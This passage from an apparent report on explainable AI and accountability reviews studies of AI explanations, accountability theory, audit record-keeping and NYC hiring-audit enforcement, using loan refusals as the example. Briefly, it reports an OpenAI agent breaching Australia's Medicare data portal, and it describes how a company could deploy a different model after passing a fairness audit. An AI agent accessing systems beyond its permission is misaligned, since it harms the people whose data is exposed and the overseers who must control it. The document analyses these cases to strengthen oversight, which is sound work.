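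Later reviews mostly agree. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people given advice without explanations by only 0.09. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 0.09 is less than one point. The gain from adding explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias in their methods, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference, so a bank can't expect to solve the problem by replacing Shapley values with counterfactuals.

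The evidence from medicine is just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* counted 13 studies, in which explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

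Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 papers and separated out the studies that told people after each case whether they had been right. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range included no benefit.

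This makes sense, because people can only learn which explanations to distrust if they find out which advice was wrong. But no study in the analysis randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Loan officers would also struggle to get this feedback, because a borrower may take a year to default, and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

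### Explanations written by language models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model's explanations affected the decisions of 320 people. Each person made 20 predictions, either about whether someone earned above a certain amount or about whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

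None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw neutral reasons than when they saw none, and the increase seemed to come largely from cases where the model was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had not planned that last analysis, so it is weaker evidence. Everyone learned the right answer after each case, so even with feedback, explanations don't reliably improve accuracy, at least not within 20 decisions.

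A trial with radiologists looks more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others received a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given little or no explanation.

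Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give only limited support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. The step-by-step advice was also more accurate, with GPT-4 getting 16 of the 20 cases right in that form and 15 in the plain one. The advantage of step-by-step advice remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the comparison was limited to cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. That comparison left out some of the cases where explanations might have mattered most, so the question is still open.

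The list of five suggestions was clearly risky because radiologists chose the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else.

### The parole study

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, but Daish and colleagues tested whether people would decide more fairly if they saw how biased the AI was. They recruited 48 Americans without legal expertise, with equal numbers of black and white men and women, and asked them to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles with photographs.

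The profiles came from the COMPAS data, but Daish and colleagues copied each criminal record across races and sexes, so that neither was related to reoffending. Everyone took part in all three conditions, in varying order:

1. They made 8 decisions alone.
2. They made 16 decisions with a recommendation from an AI.
3. They made 32 decisions with a recommendation and a *bias display*, a chart showing how strongly the AI supposedly favoured one race and which inputs contributed to that.

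For each person, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between their results for black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group did better. These are the averages, with gaps in percentage points:

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Share of those denied parole who reoffended | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
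| Gap in correct decisions: race / sex | 26.6 / 24.5 | 16.7 / 17.2 | 11.1 / 11.0 |
| Gap in share denied parole: race / sex | 27.1 / 22.9 | 18.8 / 18.8 | 14.4 / 11.7 |
| Gap in wrongly denying people who didn't reoffend: race / sex | 39.6 / 29.2 | 19.8 / 22.9 | 17.0 / 12.9 |
| Gap in wrongly releasing people who did: race / sex | 34.4 / 36.6 | 26.0 / 27.1 | 19.8 / 18.2 |
| Gap in precision of denials: race / sex | 35.4 / 34.4 | 27.8 / 28.5 | 20.6 / 20.5 |

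Seven of the ten gaps differed significantly between conditions. The exceptions were the two gaps in precision and the racial gap in wrongly releasing people. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but denials became more accurate. People agreed with the AI about equally often with and without the display (57% and 59%), and they found the version with the display the hardest to use.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the displays made people fairer, but the number of decisions differed between conditions, and small samples can produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time about people of either race would, on average, show a racial gap in accuracy of about 27 points over eight decisions (four for each race), 19 over 16 decisions and 14 over 32. The reported gaps were close to these, at 27, 17 and 11 points.

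So the apparent improvement may come mostly or entirely from counting more decisions. This would also explain why the gap between the sexes shrank by about as much as the racial gap, even though the display showed only racial bias. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but a repeat with the same number of decisions in each condition would be more convincing. The 45.3% is also puzzling. Half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time and denied parole to somebody must have been right about most of those denials. Perhaps the average includes people who denied almost nobody.

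Even if the effect is real, the study did not test the most practical question, which is whether a true warning would help people correct a model that is usually right but unfair to one group. Daish and colleagues generated the bias displays at random, so a display showing strong bias was unrelated to the advice beside it. They also balanced the advice to be right exactly half the time and to treat both races alike, so participants had no biased model to detect. The study also does not show whether parole boards would respond as these volunteers did.

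### Why explanations fail, and what worked better

Checking an explanation takes much more effort than agreeing with the model. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solving mazes relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking it much easier than solving the maze themselves. Many explanations of scores don't make checking that easy. A reviewer who reads that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 0.25 still has to find out whether the applicant missed them.

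People may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people handled wrong advice best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its explanations by customer or staff satisfaction could therefore choose the ones that least help people handle wrong advice.

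In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation had not made them more accurate. An overconfident reviewer has less reason to ask a colleague or recheck the file.

Some designs have done better:

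- **Showing uncertainty.** In an earlier experiment by Marusich and colleagues, telling people how uncertain the model was improved their decisions more than the prediction alone did. A reviewer can then concentrate on the doubtful cases.
- **Making people check.** *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends requiring an answer to a question such as why the advice might be wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which measures to reduce over-reliance also slowed people down.
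- **Explaining the model before the work starts.** In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who first learned how an AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability, and so at choosing which tasks to hand over to it.

Another proposal, from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is to offer supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that they would just persuade people who already trust the system to trust it more.

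A bank can test which of these suits its reviewers by giving them old applications whose outcomes it knows, planting some errors (such as listing a repaid debt as still owed), and counting how many errors they catch with and without explanations. It should repeat the test after a few months, because most experiments last less than a day and can't show whether people grow more careful or more complacent.

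### Whether explanations help the people affected

Unlike a doctor or a reviewer, the refused applicant doesn't have to judge whether the model is generally accurate, and she knows things about herself that the bank doesn't. If the letter wrongly says "You owe £3,000 on a car loan", she can see the mistake at once, but if it says only "Your debts are too high", she may assume that the bank has its facts right. So an explanation could help her find an error in her record even if explanations do little to help professionals. It is much less likely to help her find bias, because she sees only her own case.

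Some evidence suggests that explanations help people without specialist knowledge. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found that lay readers of radiology reports made more accurate final judgements when the AI's answer came with an explanation. But these readers were judging medical text, not contesting a decision about themselves.

Understanding a decision is also different from thinking it fair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five styles of written explanation. The explanations generally improved understanding, but people's views of a decision's fairness depended more on whether it went their way. A bank therefore can't use complaints about unfairness to judge how well its letters explain decisions,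 and a fall in complaints may only mean that the letters have become more persuasive.

None of the experiments described here measured whether explanations lead to successful appeals. To test that, a bank could randomly send refused applicants either a general reason or the specific facts behind the score, and check a sample of files in both groups for errors. It would then count how many people with an error noticed it, how many appealed, and how many got the decision changed. Suppose 100 people in each group have an error in their file. If 60 notice it with the detailed letter and 20 with the general one, the detailed letter is better at revealing mistakes. If only five in each group get the decision changed, the obstacle is the appeals process rather than the wording of the letter.

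## Making someone answer for the outcome

A detailed refusal letter may show the applicant that the bank still counts a debt she has repaid. What happens next depends on who has to answer her complaint. If the bank can ignore it without consequences, a more detailed letter only helps her understand the mistake.

### What accountability consists of

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an *actor*, such as an official or a company, and a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament, a manager or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

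The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. Audit offices, for example, can expose waste but usually have to leave enforcement to parliament. Some consequence must still be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

A good refusal letter supplies only part of this:

| What Bovens requires | What the letter supplies |
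|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The bank's name, and a forum only if she has somewhere to complain |
| A duty to give an account | Nothing in itself, since the duty has to come from a law, a contract or a regulator |
| Explanation and justification of the actor's conduct | An account of the score, but usually not of the bank's own choices |
| Questions | Something to ask about, but nobody who must reply |
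| Judgement | Some evidence for whoever judges |
| Possible consequences | None |

The third row is easy to overlook. Shapley values describe how a model arrived at 540, but they don't explain why the bank bought that model, set the cut-off at 580 or failed to update her file. Someone could be held to account for those things. In Britain she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if she accepts it. The letter would help her there, but the bank has to answer because of the ombudsman's power.

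*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later paper by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism for holding someone to account. The applicant needs the mechanism, but a company that calls itself accountable on its website usually means the virtue.

### What openness leaves out

Publishing more about the system does not fill the empty rows. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency. Besides overlong documents and models that even their engineers can't interpret, they include:

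- Exposure changes little if the exposed organisation has no reason to fear it. Data brokers have survived years of calls for openness.
- Disclosure puts the work on individuals, who must find the information, understand it and act on it.
- A disclosure describes the system at one moment, and the system may change the next week.

Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, rules and institutions around a model as well as the model itself. In the loan example, that means asking who sends the bank its data on debts and who at the bank may overrule a score. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. One refused applicant is a poor audience for a bank's technical documents, but a consumer group or a regulator with a few statisticians would be a better one.

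### Whether explanations shift the blame

Some critics think explanations can make accountability worse. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that after-the-fact explanations can draw blame away from developers.

People judge blame partly by a person's reasons for acting. When software appears to give reasons for a refusal, people may think it chose to refuse, and blame it instead of the company that built it. A counterfactual explanation can shift blame to the applicant. "If you had missed no payments, we would have approved your loan" suggests that she controlled the result, although she chose neither the inputs nor the cut-off. A developer that wants to avoid blame can pick explanations that encourage people to blame the software or the applicant instead.

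The argument is plausible but mostly untested. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Those experiments show that people blame software, but not that explanations make them blame it more. The applicant's opinion also doesn't change who is legally liable. If the law requires the bank to correct her record, the bank must do so even if she blames the computer.

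Blame matters at the start of the process because somebody has to complain. An applicant who concludes that the refusal was her own fault won't look for the mistake in her file. The bank can reduce this risk by writing "We refused your application because our records show that you owe £3,000" instead of "The system has determined that you do not qualify." The first wording makes clear who decided and what she can dispute.

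Lima and colleagues recommend readable models where possible, because these keep the developer's choices visible. They also want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them. They support binding regulation, since a company could use explanations to argue that it doesn't need to be regulated.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk raises a related objection to counterfactuals, though she is writing about governments. Someone who follows a counterfactual gets closer to her goal but has to accept the system's terms. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency telling parents what they must change to keep their child, where the parents would have to obey without being able to question whether the changes made sense. She wants officials to justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards set through politics. A private bank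 owes the public less than a government does, but a regulator could reasonably ask it why postcodes count at all, which a letter about a single application would not explain.

### Justification in place of explanation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that a refused borrower needs a justification. An explanation describes how a decision came about, whereas a justification gives reasons why it was right. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just report that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score from another company should meet the same standard.

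Górski bases this partly on the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) entitles a consumer to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic, significance and effects. Because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, the right applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision. He also argues that the directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring. If he is right, uncertainty about when Article 86 takes effect hardly matters to someone refused a consumer loan.

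For the refused applicant, the two kinds of letter might read:

- *Explanation:* "Existing debt lowered your score by 0.15 and missed payments lowered it by 0.25."
- *Justification:* "A credit agency's report of 3 March lists a £3,000 car loan. With that loan, your repayments would exceed 40% of your income, and our lending policy doesn't allow that."

The second letter is much easier to contest. She can send proof that she repaid the loan, or argue that the 40% limit is unreasonable.

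But a member of staff may have found a respectable reason in the lending policy for a refusal really based on the applicant's postcode. Górski's standard offers little protection against this, because it focuses on how the bank uses the score and leaves the model's inner workings closed. He also suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit invented facts, which would make convincing reasons even easier to produce. A bank should therefore send the justification to the applicant and keep a tested, faithful explanation on file, so that a regulator can check whether the two agree. The EU's top court has already required an account of the procedure "actually applied".

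### Whether accuracy is enough

Other philosophers think that neither letter should be compulsory. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case before disputing it. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a doctor can justifiably trust an opaque system if a reliable process produced it. Alex London points out that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that insisting on a readable but less accurate system can harm patients. Maya Krishnan adds that developers can find and reduce discrimination by examining outcomes, without explaining the model.

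Krishnan's point fits the evidence from Amsterdam, where officials found bias by counting mistakes. London's argument also partly applies to loans. If an opaque model wrongly refuses fewer people, a bank that rejects it in order to write clearer refusal letters will turn away more people who would have repaid. But a model's high average accuracy doesn't help an applicant refused because of a debt she has already repaid.

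Buijsman replies that even people who care only about outcomes should look beyond the model's accuracy, because people act on its output and others correct the results. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 applicants and a readable one wrongly refuses 50. If appeals reverse 5% of the opaque model's wrong refusals and 30% of the readable model's, 38 people remain wrongly refused under the opaque model and 35 under the readable one. If appeals reverse only 20% of the readable model's, 40 remain and the opaque model is better. The argument depends on how often wrong refusals are corrected, which banks could measure but researchers have largely neglected.

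He also cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those given an AI system that was 85% accurate did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. This shows that a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods have barely improved people's decisions, and suggests that they failed to give people real understanding. If so, much of his case rests on explanations that nobody can yet produce.

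His most useful proposal avoids the problem. He describes a health insurer whose AI system automatically pays high-scoring claims. Employees review the rest without AI assistance, so only a person can reject a claim, and that person can explain why. The bank could likewise automatically approve applicants who score 580 or above and send the rest to loan officers who don't see the score.

This would cost more, and the officers would still know that the model had not approved the files they received. They may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were, so the bank would have to test their decisions too. But a person would have made each refusal and could be asked about it. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system gives better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. He would then rely on other reasons for explanations, such as people's ability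 to plan their lives and speak up for themselves.

### The missing records

None of these positions helps if nobody can reconstruct the decision. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot warn that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank's decision may depend on a model from one company, software from another, data from a third and the bank's own rules. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds or later processing. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

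Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, cite a definition of *traceability* as the ability to keep track of a system's data, development and deployment, typically through documented records. Lima and colleagues, building on work by Jennifer Cobbe, want records from the moment an organisation first considers using a system. For the loan model, these would include:

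| Stage | What to record | Who records it, and who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system | Its purpose, the alternatives considered, who approved it and who set the cut-off | The bank, for its regulator |
| Building it | Data sources, labels, tests by group, known faults and excluded uses | The developer, for the bank |
| Each update | Version number, date, what changed and new test results | The developer, for the bank, before the update takes effect |
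| Each decision | The data used, with its source and date; model version, score, cut-off and any later rules; the explanation and its settings | The bank, for the applicant's reviewer and the regulator |
| Each decision by a language model | All of the above, plus the full prompt, retrieved documents, settings and original output | The bank and its software supplier |
| Human review | Who reviewed the file, what they saw, what they decided and why | The bank, for the regulator |
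| Complaints | The error, its cause, the correction and other people affected | The bank, for the developer and the data supplier |

The dates in the log matter as much as the scores. Suppose the applicant repaid her car loan on 10 February and the bank refused her on 5 March. If the log shows that the credit agency's report of 3 March still listed the debt, the agency or the car lender is probably at fault. If the report was correct but the bank used a copy from January, the bank is at fault. Without the dates, each company can blame another, and the developer can't tell whether its model needs repair.

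A bank should secure these records in its contract before it buys the system. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and to keep old versions available for as long as customers can complain. Staff whose decisions are in question should not be able to edit the log. Logs also contain a lot of personal information, so the bank needs limits on access and a date for deletion.

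### New York City's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, but few people check for the audits it requires. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates, or rates of high scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to drop a tool that does badly, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

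Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

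A December 2025 audit by New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Candidates who don't know that software screened them are also unlikely to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little checking on its own initiative.

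In Bovens's terms, the city had created an actor, a duty and a forum, but the forum asked few questions. That may be changing, as the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. It is not yet clear whether the department will use them on hiring software. The Comptroller also can't force the city to improve. A separate review in August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI, according to McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

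### When a company changes the model after its audit

Even an employer or bank that passes an audit could switch to a different model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness this could hide. An auditor checks the model's decisions on *B* cases. The company then deploys another model that gives the same answers on those cases but may differ on all the rest. In the worst case, the gap between two groups' selection rates can grow by at least

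$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

where *s*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the larger group and *N* is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two groups, and the audited model approves half of each. To favour group A, the company could approve the 250 people it had refused in that group and refuse the 250 it had approved in group B, so *N* is 500. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the gap in approval rates can grow from zero to (500 − 100)/500, or 80 percentage points, and if the auditor checks 400, it can still reach 20 points. This assumes that the auditor picks exactly the cases the company most wants to change, so a random sample would allow a larger gap.

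The result assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of answers and that the auditor never sees the model the company deploys. Both assumptions favor the company. In tests with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than the theory allows. Larger audits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

An auditor can test the second assumption by returning unannounced and drawing a random sample of real decisions from the log. It can also record a digital fingerprint of the audited model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Both checks need the records described above, which a company willing to cheat may also falsify, so the auditor should confirm some decisions with the applicants.

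### Audits of the largest AI developers

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law won't cover a bank's ordinary scoring model. New York City's experience suggests that the law's success will depend on whether officials look for missing or weak audits and how they respond when they find them.

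Two companies have meanwhile voluntarily given outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

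Someone working inside the company is more likely than an auditor checking a fixed set of answers to notice that the model in use differs from the one that passed the test. Readers also need to know how much a company has removed from a report, so evaluators should mark each redaction and say whether it affects their conclusions.

The METR staff at Anthropic have less power than the resident bank examiners Anthropic compares them to. A bank examiner works for a government that can order a bank to change its conduct or penalise it. METR can only ask questions and publish a judgement, so any consequences must come from customers, investors or officials who read it. The companies agreed to the access voluntarily, so they may also be able to narrow it later.

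### Incident reports and legal powers

A forum can't question anyone about an event it doesn't know about. The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

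An explanation of why the agent behaved as it did would not have made up for the delay. For those three months, the government couldn't investigate the breach, warn anyone or demand changes, because it didn't know the breach had happened. New York's coming 72-hour deadline for reporting serious AI incidents is meant to prevent such delays, though it covers only certain kinds of incident and only reports to state officials. A bank's contract with its developer should contain a similar deadline. If the developer discovers that a faulty data feed has marked repaid debts as unpaid, the bank needs to know before it refuses another three months of applicants.

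The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to answer, which voluntary evaluators cannot do. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

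The FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need a new AI law for this inquiry. That power could cover a company that promises safeguards it doesn't have. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The inquiry may end without a finding of wrongdoing, but the companies have to produce evidence to a body that can act on it, which comes closer to Bovens's definition than any system card does.

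### How to tell whether anyone is answerable

Williams and colleagues suggest asking who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why and by what mechanism. For a particular system, such as the bank's loan model, those questions can be made more specific:

1. Who answers for each part of the decision? There should be a named organisation and manager for the data, the model, the cut-off and the final refusal. "The algorithm" is not an answer, and neither is "the bank and its suppliers" unless a contract divides the work between them.
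2. Who can question them? The applicant needs someone with authority to reverse the refusal, and then somewhere to go outside the bank.
3. Do they have to justify their own conduct, including the choice of model and cut-off, or only describe the score?
4. What standard will the forum apply, and did the bank write its own standards down before it saw the results?
5. Can the forum obtain the data, model version and settings behind a decision made a year ago, from suppliers as well as from the bank?
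6. Does it hear about failures without relying on the victims to discover them, and how soon?
7. Can it check the system in use, at a time the bank doesn't choose?
8. What happens if the answers are bad? Someone should be able to correct the individual decision, and someone should be able to make the bank change the system or pay for the harm. Ask when either last happened.

The quickest test of accountability is to pick an application the bank refused last year and ask the bank to reconstruct the decision, name the person responsible and show what it would have done if the applicant had proved the decision wrong.
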